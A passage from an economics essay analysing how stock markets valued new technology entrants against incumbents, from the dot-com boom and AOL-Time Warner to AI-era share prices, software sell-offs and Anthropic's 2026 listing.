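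Larger firms also gained from going online. Mani Subramani and Eric Walden (2001), in *The Impact of E-Commerce Announcements on the Market Value of Firms*, studied 251 announcements from the last three months of 1998. Average gains ranged from 4.9% to 23.4% across groups of firms, and conventional firms did not gain significantly less than internet firms. Inge Geyskens, Katrijn Gielens and Marnik Dekimpe (2002), in *The Market Valuation of Internet Channel Additions*, found that newspaper publishers also gained on average when they added an internet edition, and that early followers did better than pioneers.

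These results count against a simple version of the good-news hypothesis for the 1990s, because investors evidently thought incumbents could use the internet themselves. Pastor and Veronesi's model also assumes this. But it is hard to believe that in 1998 one announcement of an online venture made a typical established firm 5% more valuable, especially since a change of name could raise a firm's share price by half in the same months. Event studies measure investors' reactions on the day, and in these years those reactions themselves need explaining.

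### AOL and Time Warner

An entrant with expensive shares can use them to buy an incumbent. On 10 January 2000 AOL, an internet service provider that had listed in 1992, agreed to merge with Time Warner, which owned magazines, film studios and cable television networks. Time Warner had more than five times AOL's revenue, but AOL's market value was about $163 billion and Time Warner's about $83 billion. AOL's shareholders received 55% of the combined company and Time Warner's received 45%. At the previous closing prices, Time Warner's shareholders received $110.63 for each $64.75 share, a premium of 71%.

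The premium depended entirely on AOL's share price. The table compares what each group owned before the deal with its stake in the combined company, first at market prices and then assuming AOL was really worth only $30 billion. It leaves out any gain from combining the businesses.

| $ billion | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| At January 2000 prices | | |
| AOL's shareholders | 163 | 135 |
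| Time Warner's shareholders | 83 | 111 |
| If AOL was worth 30 | | |
| AOL's shareholders | 30 | 62 |
| Time Warner's shareholders | 83 | 51 |

At market prices, AOL's shareholders gave away $28 billion in the merger with Time Warner. But they came out ahead if AOL was really worth less than about $100 billion, some 60% of its market price. If it was worth $30 billion, they gained $32 billion at the expense of Time Warner's shareholders. Managers who suspected AOL's shares were overpriced would have had good reason to accept these terms, but so would managers who expected large gains from putting magazines and films online or who wanted a steadier business, so we can't infer their motive from the terms alone.

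AOL's merger with Time Warner closed in January 2001, and in 2002 the combined company reported a loss of almost $99 billion, mostly from writing down the value of what it had bought. Its shares ended that year at about $13. Investors who had held Time Warner since before the announcement had lost about 70%, slightly more than the Nasdaq Composite had lost over the same three years. AOL's original shareholders had lost over 80%, but without the deal they would have had no claim on Time Warner's studios and cable networks. Some Time Warner shareholders thus lost money in the dot-com crash without having chosen to buy a dot-com.

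### What the boom left behind

The fall in internet share prices overstates the resources the economy lost. Internet firms raised about $33 billion from listings in the year to March 2000, while Ofek and Richardson put the sector's value just before the crash at around $900 billion. Most of the value that disappeared had never been cash held by the firms. When an investor bought shares from an earlier owner and the price collapsed, the buyer's loss matched the seller's gain. The economy as a whole lost only what the firms had spent on things that turned out to be useless.

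Whether the dot-com firms created more value than they used up depends on the few that succeeded. At the end of 2002, close to the bottom of the market, eBay, Yahoo and Amazon were together worth a little under $40 billion, more than all the internet listings of the peak year had raised. All three had listed earlier, so this comparison only indicates scale. A full accounting would also include venture capital and later share sales as costs, and the value to customers as a benefit.

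Most dot-com firms never listed, so they cannot be studied through share prices. In *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?*, Brent Goldfarb, David Kirsch and David Miller (2007) traced what became of companies whose founders had sent business plans to an American venture capital firm. Nearly half were still operating five years after they started, a survival rate about as good as in earlier new industries. If far too many firms had entered, more of them should have failed.

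Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller suggest that there may have been too few dot-com firms. Investors believed that the first firm to grow large would take its whole market, so they put a lot of money into a few firms and passed over ideas that would have made modest profits on a small scale. They could still have overpaid for shares in the firms they chose. The evidence on survival is better than the evidence on how many firms should have existed. The sample includes only founders who asked for venture capital, and a firm with two employees counts as a survivor just as Amazon does.

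## Which firms kept their value over the following decades

In 1998, the firms that had listed on US exchanges during the 1920s were together worth nearly $1.5 trillion. According to Jovanovic, they were worth far more than the firms that listed in any other decade before the 1960s, and almost as much as those that listed in the 1970s. Firms that listed between 1918 and 1934 did much better than those that listed just before or after.

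Jovanovic thinks the comparison with the 1970s is especially favourable to the older firms, because investment was nearly four times as high in the 1970s as in the 1920s. But that total covers investment by all firms, and he suspects that much of it went to firms listed before 1970. The 1920s firms also had fifty more years to grow, buy competitors and sell new shares. The $1.5 trillion is good evidence that they lasted, but it doesn't show that they made better use of their money.

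Their position did weaken in the computer era. Firms that listed before 1935 lost 2.2% of their share of the market each year until the early 1970s, and 3.4% a year after 1974. The first rate halves a group's share in about 31 years, and the second in about 20. Jovanovic blames the older firms' difficulty in adopting computers, though cheaper listing for small firms after 1972 would have had a similar effect.

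### Electrical listings against computer listings

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *Two Technological Revolutions*, claim that firms that listed in the electrical era created more lasting value than firms that listed in the computer era. The first of their two reasons is that computers became cheaper much faster than electricity. If the price falls described earlier had been steady, computing would have become about 21% cheaper each year after 1960, and electricity about 2% cheaper each year over the twentieth century. A firm that spends 100 on computers then faces competitors who can buy the same capacity for 10 ten years later. If the price of electrical equipment had fallen as fast as the price of electricity, those competitors would have paid 79 for the same equipment. Each generation of computer firms therefore loses more of its value to the next than electrical firms did.

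Their other reason is that incumbents adapted to the microcomputer fairly quickly, perhaps because they were more likely to be taken over than firms had been 70 to 100 years earlier. This and Jovanovic's account of why the pre-1935 firms declined could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Old firms may have adopted computers more slowly than new firms did, but faster than the steam-powered firms of the 1890s adopted electricity.

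The claim has held up poorly. Its data end around 2003, when Amazon made up 0.14% of the US market. *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder 2026) measures wealth creation, the dollars that shareholders gained beyond what they would have earned from one-month Treasury bills. By the end of 2025 Amazon had created $2.27 trillion, according to the investment adviser IFA. Amazon, Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) had together created about $19.5 trillion, or 21.4% of the net wealth that US shares had created since 1926. All five listed between 1980 and 2004.

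These figures are only roughly comparable with Jovanovic's because wealth creation and market value are different measures. But if the 1920s firms had kept pace with the S&P 500 index after 1998, they would have been worth about $8 trillion by 2025, less than half the wealth that five computer-era firms had created. Jovanovic's 2000 prediction that the surviving internet firms would more than make up for the failures was a more accurate forecast of value than the 2003 paper's.

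Falling computer prices may still have ruined many entrants. This argument applies best to firms whose advantage lay in the machines they owned. It applies less well to Microsoft, whose customers would have had to replace their software to leave, or to Nvidia, which designs the chips that make old ones obsolete.

### Why a cohort's value is not an investor's return

A cohort's value, like market capitalisation, rises when its firms issue new shares and excludes the dividends they have paid. A group of firms can therefore become very large without having been a good investment. Suppose an old cohort and a new one start with the same value. The old one grows slowly and pays high dividends, while the new one pays none and sells new shares every year to finance its growth. The new cohort could become larger even if the old one gave its investors a higher return.

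| | Old cohort | New cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rise in share price | 4% | 8% |
| Yearly dividend, relative to price | 6% | none |
| Yearly growth in the number of shares | none | 3.7% |
| Value of the cohort after 20 years | 219 | 965 |
| Value of an investor's original 100, with dividends reinvested | 673 | 466 |

After 20 years the new cohort is worth more than four times as much as the old one, but part of its value is money that later shareholders paid in. An investor who bought the old cohort is considerably richer than one who bought the new one.

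Siegel and Schwartz (2006), in *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies*, followed the 500 firms that made up the S&P 500 when it began in March 1957. By the end of 2003, the index's compilers had added 917 others, and only 125 of the original firms survived intact. The survivors' market value grew 6.44% a year, compared with 9.13% for the index. But an investor who kept reinvesting in the survivors earned 11.31% a year, compared with 10.85% for the index.

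To avoid judging only the firms that lasted, Siegel and Schwartz assumed that an investor held every firm from the start and moved the money when a firm merged or went private. In another version, the investor kept all shares, including those received in mergers and spin-offs, and put the cash from buyouts into the index. That investor earned 11.40% a year, enough to turn $1 into about $157 over almost 47 years, compared with $125 for the index.

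The results for individual firms varied enormously. General Electric, AT&T and General Motors, all leading entrants of the electrical era, were among the five largest firms in 1957:

| | Yearly return, 1957-2003 | Final value of $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 19.75% | $4,626 |
| General Electric | 12.21% | $220 |
| IBM | 11.94% | $197 |
| S&P 500, with later additions | 10.85% | $125 |
| AT&T, including spin-offs | 10.50% | $107 |
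| General Motors | 8.28% | $41 |
| U.S. Steel | 4.61% | $8 |

IBM beat the index even though it lost control of the personal computer market, but a cigarette company performed best of all. Of the 20 best performers among the surviving firms, 18 sold medicines or everyday consumer goods.

Siegel and Schwartz think that later additions did worse mainly because firms tend to join the index when they are fashionable and expensive. Of the 125 technology firms that had joined by 2003, 36 joined in 1999 and 2000. Those that joined in 2000 later lagged the technology sector by 12 percentage points a year. Index funds also had to buy each new member, which in the 1990s raised its share price by about 8.5% between the announcement and the day it joined.

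The original portfolio's lead over the index is less impressive than the stories behind it. By 2003 about a third of the portfolio was in oil and other energy shares, and without oil companies its lead falls from 0.55 percentage points a year to 0.23. The lead also depends on the end date. At the end of 1999 the original firms were slightly behind the index, and they regained the lead only when technology shares crashed. Technology shares have since done very well, and the original portfolio had little money in them, so extending the calculation to 2025 would probably favour the updated index.

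### Old and new industries since 1900

The longest comparison of industries, by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, starts in 1900, when railways made up 63% of the value of the US stock market. Railways make up less than 1% today, yet since 1900 their shares have returned more than the market as a whole and more than shares in the newer technologies that competed with them.

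An industry can shrink this much and still earn its shareholders good returns, because its share of the market also falls when firms in other industries list and when it pays out profits instead of reinvesting them. Low expectations also help returns by keeping share prices down. In Siegel and Schwartz's data, the energy sector shrank from about 22% of the S&P 500 to 6% between 1957 and 2003 but beat the index, while finance grew from under 1% to more than 20% and lagged it. Changes in a sector's size accounted for less than a third of the differences in sector returns.

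But the railway figures begin after the bankruptcies of the 1890s, which had already cost many shareholders their money. They show how shareholders in a mature industry fared, and reveal little about the investors who financed the original track.

New industries have not been a bad investment either. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles* (2026), which summarizes the yearbook, gives technology shares a return of 14.1% a year over the previous 29 years, compared with 10.0% for the US market. At those rates, $1 becomes about $46 in technology and $16 in the market. Even an investor who bought the technology sector at the dot-com peak in March 2000 would have beaten the market by the end of 2025, although the Nasdaq Composite did not pass its 2000 peak until 2015.

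Dimson and his colleagues conclude that investors should not avoid either new or old industries, because they sometimes expect too much of new technologies and sometimes too little. This is sensible advice, but it depends on prices at the end of 2025, when the US market was more concentrated in a few firms than it had been for at least a century. A large fall in technology shares would weaken the evidence for the new industries but barely change the evidence for railways.

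### What buyers of new listings earned

Buying an industry is different from buying its entrants on the day they list. Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida, calculates the average return on US IPOs since 1980 over the three years after their first day of trading. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter 2026) compares this return with those of the market and of older firms with a similar size and market-to-book ratio. The table combines these figures with some from the 2025 edition, which covers firms that listed up to 2023.

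| IPOs | Number | Three-year return | Compared with the market (percentage points) | Compared with similar firms (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980-2024 | 9,253 | 19.1% | −20.5 | −8.9 |
| Technology | 3,334 | 21.8% | −12.7 | −0.4 |
| Other industries | 5,919 | 17.6% | −24.9 | −13.7 |
| Listed in 1999-2000 | 856 | −53.1% | −31.8 | −58.9 |
| Yearly sales under $100 million | 5,168 | 5.8% | −33.7 | −17.6 |
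| Yearly sales of $100 million or more | 4,013 | 36.9% | −2.8 | +2.7 |

On average, investors who bought new listings at the end of the first day of trading trailed the market by about 5% a year. Technology firms did better than other new listings, and about as well as similar firms that had been listed for longer. Their shortfall against the market may therefore have more to do with being small and expensive than with being new. Firms with low sales did worst.

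Investors who got shares before trading began did much better. Banks sell most IPO shares to chosen investors at an offer price, and technology shares rose an average of 31% above that price on the first day. Measured from the offer price, technology listings beat the market by about 16 percentage points over three years. Much of an entrant's early gain therefore went to founders, early backers and the banks' clients, at the expense of ordinary investors who bought on the exchange.

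Ritter gives each firm equal weight, which shows how a typical new listing performs but not how much value a cohort creates. Three years is also a short time to judge a technology. Fortune (2026) reports that firms that listed in 1999 lost 48% on average over three years. Nvidia also listed that year, and it created about $4.5 trillion for shareholders between 2017 and 2025. In Ritter's data, all the technology firms that listed from 1995 to 2000 had a combined value of about $1.2 trillion at the end of their first trading days. Nvidia and Amazon alone have since created more than five times that amount.

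Even that doesn't prove that buying the whole group was a good investment. Money that grows by 8% a year becomes almost seven times as large in 25 years, so the group had to create a lot of value just to match an ordinary investment in shares. Other survivors also contributed, and answering the question properly would require tracking every firm, including those that other companies bought.

### How few firms created most of the wealth

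Bessembinder followed 29,754 US shares from 1926 to 2025. Their average return while listed was more than 30,000%, but the median was a loss of 6.9%. A share can lose at most 100% but can gain any amount, so over long periods a handful of shares pull the average far above the median.

Measured in dollars, about 59% of the 29,081 firms left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have, losing $10.7 trillion relative to the bills. The gains of another 37% offset those losses. The remaining 1,082 firms, fewer than 4%, account for the entire $91 trillion of net wealth creation, and 46 firms account for half of it. An earlier study, described on the W. P. Carey School of Business page *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, found that 2.4% of firms worldwide created all the net wealth between 1991 and 2020.

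This concentration has increased quickly:

| Period | Net wealth created | Firms that created half of it | Largest single contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926-2016 | $42.6 trillion | 89 | Exxon Mobil, 2.9% |
| 2017-2025 | $48.4 trillion | 13 | Nvidia, 9.3% |
| 1926-2025 | $91.0 trillion | 46 | not comparable |

More than half of a century's wealth creation, measured in dollars, came in the last nine years. Dollar totals favour recent years because firms are much larger than they used to be. The totals also include what investors at the end of 2025 expected from AI, so if Nvidia's shares halved, its contribution would fall by trillions of dollars even if its profits didn't change.

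The firms that created the most wealth were not always the best investments. Altria, formerly Philip Morris, had the highest return over the century, at 16.5% a year, which turned $1 into about $4.4 million. Apple and Nvidia created more wealth in dollars because much more money was invested in them when they grew.

Because wealth creation is so concentrated, a few firms determine how well a cohort of listings performs. If Nvidia had gone bankrupt in 2002, the 1999 listings would look like one of the worst groups in the record. Such winners look obvious in hindsight, but in Morrow (2026), *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, Bessembinder stresses that identifying them afterwards is different from picking them in advance. Knowing in 1999 that the internet would change the economy would have helped little in choosing Nvidia, which then made graphics chips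 for video games.

Recent entrants also typically do worse than earlier ones. The median share's ten-year return averaged 63.6% in the six decades up to 1985 and only 5.8% in the four decades after. Bessembinder attributes this partly to the many young, small firms that listed in the 1970s and 1980s and did not survive. The computer era produced both the largest winners and a great many losing shares.

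### What competitors' inventions cost a firm

Returns show which firms lost value, but not whether new technology was the reason. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues looked for a more direct link by estimating the value of patents held by listed US firms from 1926 to 2010. The patent office publishes details of new patents every Tuesday, so they measured how far the owner's share price moved relative to the market over the following three days and multiplied that by the firm's market value. If a firm worth $10 billion beats the market by 1%, the raw estimate for its patent is $100 million.

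Kogan and colleagues estimate that patent news explains only about 3% of the variance in returns over the three days they measure, and they adjust for the other movements by assuming that a patent is never worth less than zero. For a $10 billion firm whose shares typically move 2% a day for unrelated reasons, the formula values a patent at about $49 million if the share price doesn't react, and $55 million if it rises by 5%. The estimate therefore depends much more on the firm's size and volatility than on what investors thought of the patent. It does carry some information, since the price reaction predicts how often later patents cite the invention.

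With this measure, firms that innovate become more productive and produce more, while firms whose competitors innovate become less productive in the short run. Capital and workers move from firms that don't innovate to firms in the same industry that do. More firms also disappear in industries with more innovation. These results fit the idea that new technology takes business from firms that fail to keep up, and they cover 85 years rather than a single crash.

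Incumbents can be winners or losers, because a few very large firms produce a disproportionate share of innovation and which firms those are changes from decade to decade. The measure also excludes private companies. Kogan and colleagues argue that this matters little because listed firms do most of the research. However, they also cite an estimate that venture capital accounts for 3% of research spending but 15% of industrial innovations, so the measure may miss some of the competitors that hurt incumbents most.

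## How markets have priced AI firms and their rivals since 2022

OpenAI, a private company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The S&P 500 closed at 4,080 that day and had risen 91%, to about 7,800, by October 2026. Incumbents as a group gained value after AI reached the public, whereas they lost about half their value in 1973-74.

The gains were very uneven. Shares in makers of AI chips rose the most. Shares in Amazon, Microsoft and the other large technology companies that fund AI and run it in their data centres also rose, but by late 2026 their spending was making investors nervous. Companies that sell software, data or IT services lost more than a quarter of their value in early 2026 and then recovered. The leading AI developers stayed private for almost the whole period. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first large American company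 whose main business is AI development to list its shares.

### Firms whose workers could use ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang tested whether investors favoured firms whose employees did work that ChatGPT could speed up. They took 19,265 tasks from a US database of occupations and had one of OpenAI's models score each one. A task counted as exposed if a worker with a tool like ChatGPT could do it equally well in half the time or less, either immediately or once developers had added features such as access to a company's data. They combined the scores by occupation, then used millions of online employee profiles to estimate each listed firm's mix of occupations.

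"Generative AI and Firm Values" compared the fifth of firms most exposed to generative AI with the least exposed fifth. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the most exposed firms earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more, which adds up to about 5%. By the end of March 2023 the gap was over 9%. The gap was about as large among firms in the same industry, so a rally in technology shares cannot be the whole explanation.

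Finance and transport shares did badly overall in those two weeks. Within finance, firms with more exposed workers did better than the rest, but in real estate they did worse. Eisfeldt and colleagues suggest that investors may have expected entrants to displace the exposed real-estate firms. In the 2024 version of the paper, they added that the effect of exposure was stronger for firms with more data. They also separated workers whose core tasks were exposed from those with only side tasks exposed. Firms' later hiring and profits supported the idea that AI was replacing labour rather than making it more valuable.

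The same two weeks also brought news about interest rates. The chairman of the Federal Reserve signalled slower rate rises on the day ChatGPT came out, and an inflation report and a rate decision followed on 13 and 14 December. Exposed firms had fewer physical assets and a higher Tobin's q, and shares in such firms tend to react strongly to interest rates. Comparing firms within an industry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The gap also kept widening for several weeks, which suggests either that investors took time to understand ChatGPT or that something else was moving the same shares.

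The result concerns the labour a firm uses, not the products it sells. Suppose a software company has sales of 100, wages of 60 and other costs of 20, and so a profit of 20. If AI cuts the wage bill by a quarter, profit rises to 35. But if customers can use the same AI to write their own software, and demand a 20% discount, profit falls to 15 even with the lower wage bill. Investors reacted mainly to the first possibility in 2022 and to the second in early 2026. IBM had the most exposed workforce among the largest US firms in the 2023 study, which at the time was a reason to expect its shares to do well. They fell 13% on 23 February 2026, which the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* attributes to vague fears about what AI would mean for the company.

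### How prices moved when new models came out

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They combined the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one measure, then estimated each firm's AI beta, which is high if its shares tend to rise in weeks when AI use grows quickly.

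The fifth of firms with the highest AI betas went on to beat the lowest fifth by 0.60% a week. The gap was also wider when leading developers released new models:

| Comparison of high and low AI betas | Difference in return |
|---|---|
| All weeks | 0.60% a week |
| All weeks, after removing exposure to semiconductor shares | 0.35% a week |
| Weeks without a major release by a leading developer | 0.34% a week |
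| Five days around 29 such releases | 1.7% |
| The same, after adjusting for standard risk factors | 0.9% |

A return of 0.60% a week is about 37% a year, far more than investors normally require for bearing a risk. Borri and colleagues accept that the gap may partly reflect investors changing their minds about which firms AI would help. A two-year boom is too short to separate that effect from a lasting reward for risk. Controlling for semiconductor shares removes about two-fifths of the gap, so a good part of what looks like exposure to AI in general was exposure to chip makers.

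The results around releases are also less precise than they look. The five-day windows for the 29 releases total 145 trading days, or up to a quarter of the whole period, so they must contain much unrelated news. The adjusted figure of 0.9% is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

Borri and colleagues found a gap of 0.52% a week when they measured AI use with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and 0.23% with open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) estimates that yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points in the 15 days after the release of a closed model and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points after the release of an open one. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved less.

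Lower bond yields could also raise share prices. A firm with constant profits would be worth about 3% more if its discount rate fell from 5% to 4.85%. Most of this effect cancels out when two groups of firms are compared, but not all of it if the firms that gain from AI earn more of their profits far in the future.

Cheap models from China tested a different expectation, that progress in AI would need ever more chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after investors had seen analyses of how little computing power it seemed to need. Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value on the 27th. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares this with the release of Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, when prices moved almost immediately. Shares in Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese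 developer, fell 35.1% during the Kimi K3 episode. Other major news came out in both periods, so neither figure isolates the effect of the model's release. Still, the fall in Zhipu's price is a reason not to treat AI developers as one group whose shares rise together.

### Chip makers and the companies that pay them

Investors found it easier to identify the suppliers of AI than its eventual winners. The UCLA Anderson Review reported early on that Nvidia had gained 150% and Meta 142% since ChatGPT's release, and that investors had at first seen Google's parent, Alphabet, as a likely loser. The Philadelphia Semiconductor index later rose 87.5% between the start of 2026 and 6 October (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*).

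Nvidia did not share in that year's rise. By 12 November its shares were down over 14% for 2026 and back at their July 2025 price (Tangermann, *It's a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, 2026). Much of the loss came in the week when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and the company lost about $800 billion in value (AFP, *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). That news was specific to Nvidia, but even with the $800 billion added back, the company would have been worth only about as much as at the start of the year. The gains in the chip index must therefore have come from other companies, and investors who correctly predicted demand for AI chips in 2026 could still have lost money on Nvidia.

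The demand comes largely from a few incumbents. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't comparable with one year's spending. Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than their businesses generated.

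The return on this spending depends partly on customers that the same companies finance. When Anthropic listed, it sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips, run data centres or both. Anthropic had nearly $900 billion of computing commitments to partners including Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Critics worry that such circular deals make demand look stronger than it is.

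The private sale is too small to support that, since $26 billion is only about 3% of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The more serious risk is that the suppliers' future sales depend on money the developers don't yet have. If Anthropic's growth stalled, its suppliers' shares would fall because they would lose both expected revenue and the value of their stakes.

### Software shares fell by a quarter and recovered

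Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an AI agent that works with the files on a user's computer and can build simple applications, on 12 January 2026. Less than a week later, shares in subscription software companies were down 15% for the year, and the accounting-software firm Intuit had just finished its worst week since 2022, according to Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026).

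A steeper fall followed in early February, after Anthropic released eleven plug-ins that adapted Cowork to fields such as law and finance. According to the newsletter Memorandum, software, financial-services and asset-management stocks lost $285 billion in value within 48 hours. Indian IT-services shares fell too. Fortune reported that Anthropic had presented the plug-ins as a fairly minor update. Later that week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model that was better at financial research, and shares in financial-data companies fell. Investors nicknamed the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's term for subscription software.

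The S&P 500's software and services index lost about $1 trillion between 28 January and 10 February, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026). This figure overstates the losses of firms that AI might replace, because the index includes Microsoft. Microsoft's shares fell by about a tenth on 29 January, when investors reacted to its results and worried about its heavy spending on data centres rather than about AI replacing it.

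Jose reports that the index lost more than 26% between late January and its April low. Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications instead of paying for software. A fall that large can happen without investors expecting a quick collapse. If a firm's profits are constant and its discount rate is 10%, its shares lose 26% when investors come to believe that the profits will stop after about 14 years. At a 5% discount rate, the figure is about 28 years.

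*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) tests whether investors were singling out particular business models, using the share prices of 31 firms around three pieces of AI news between January and March. In the three days around 24 February, companies that service old computer systems fell about 2.6% more than the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A score for each firm's exposure to old technology had no detectable effect. With so few firms, a single fall like IBM's on 23 February could produce much of the difference.

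The recovery began in late June. By 6 October the index was up 5% for the year and at its highest since November 2025. By mid-October a fund that holds software shares had gained 41% since April, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture had reported strong profits, and several software companies had formed partnerships with AI developers. Shares in the security firms CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled in 2026 because their customers were spending more on protection.

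Higher profit forecasts for 2026 explain only a small part of the rebound. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast for the sector's profit growth that year from 13.8% to 20.6%, which increased expected profits by about 6%. The index had to rise 35% from its low to undo a 26% fall, so most of the rebound must have come from greater confidence in profits after 2026 or from a lower discount rate. Results for 2026 can't show whether that confidence is justified, because the fear in February was about later years. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be running and AI could write software at a larger scale.

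### Anthropic lists while OpenAI stays private

Anthropic was growing fast when it listed. Its revenue rose twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion and reached $11.5 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). An updated filing on 2 November showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) also reports a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares). The filing listed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which Anthropic can honour only if it keeps growing or raising money.

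News reports differ widely on Anthropic's value when it went public. Using the same price range, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives a value of up to $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives a figure almost 40% higher. For the first day's close, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion, but *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) gives about $1.75 trillion.

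The valuations differ mostly because they use different share counts. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 13 billion shares for the low figures and about 18 billion for the high ones. The extra 5 billion are probably shares that Anthropic hasn't issued yet but will owe to employees and to holders of its convertible notes. The table applies both counts to the main prices.

| | Price per share | Value with 13 billion shares ($ trillion) | Value with 18 billion shares ($ trillion) |
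|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the first price range, 10 November | $78 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| IPO price, 18 November | $83 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| First day's close | $97.17 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Close in early December | $119.68 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The higher share count better reflects what investors think the whole business is worth, because the extra shares will dilute everyone else's. Market capitalisation normally uses the lower count.

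Anthropic's share price moved a great deal in its first two weeks of trading. The shares traded at roughly $82 in late November, slightly below the IPO price, and above $110 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives the close as $119.68.

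The small number of shares available to trade may have contributed to these swings. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the IPO, or about 6% of the higher share count. That is close to the fraction of Palm that 3Com sold and well below what dot-com firms typically sold. The research firm Intropic expected funds that track share indexes, which buy regardless of price, to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. A small group of buyers and sellers was therefore setting the value of the entire company, though this does not show that Anthropic was overpriced.

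At the IPO price and the higher share count, investors paid about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales. Online retailers traded at about 16 times sales in February 2000. The comparison doesn't make Anthropic's price unreasonable, because its sales were growing much faster than most companies' ever do and it was close to covering its operating costs, but it does show that the price already included a lot of later growth. Talley Leger, a strategist quoted by Reuters, warned small investors against buying on the first day. Ritter's averages support the warning, though only weakly for firms with large sales.

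OpenAI was still private in early December, and Reuters described it as the industry's next major listing. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had lowered its valuation target to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion between September and November. The valuation target is weaker evidence than a share price because OpenAI had not necessarily found buyers at that valuation, and because investors in private companies often receive protections against loss that make the headline figure look higher.

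### Where the market's rise came from

Incumbents accounted for most of the increase in US market capitalisation after 2022. The members of the S&P 500 were worth about $34 trillion when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a 91% rise in the index added about $31 trillion. Nearly all of that gain came from companies rising in value while they were in the index, because the index's divisor is adjusted to cancel the effect of adding a new member. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November, but neither had joined the index when Anthropic listed.

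The table compares three of the largest incumbents with the largest entrants. The 2022 values are approximate, and the 2026 values for listed companies come from ABC News.

| $ trillion | 30 November 2022 | 19 November 2026 | Part of the accounting identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.4 | 5.1 | revaluation |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 3.8 | revaluation |
| Nvidia | 0.4 | 3.6 | revaluation |
| SpaceX | private | 1.95 | new listing |
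| Anthropic | private | 1.3 to 1.75 | new listing |
| OpenAI | private | 1.25 (private target) | not counted |

Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia gained $7.8 trillion between them, about a quarter of the revaluation. SpaceX was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and its listing and Anthropic's together added between $3.4 and $3.9 trillion. On these figures, incumbents supplied close to nine-tenths of the combined rise. This rough estimate leaves out smaller listings, share buybacks and firms outside the S&P 500. It also uses October prices, but US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows by the day Anthropic listed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

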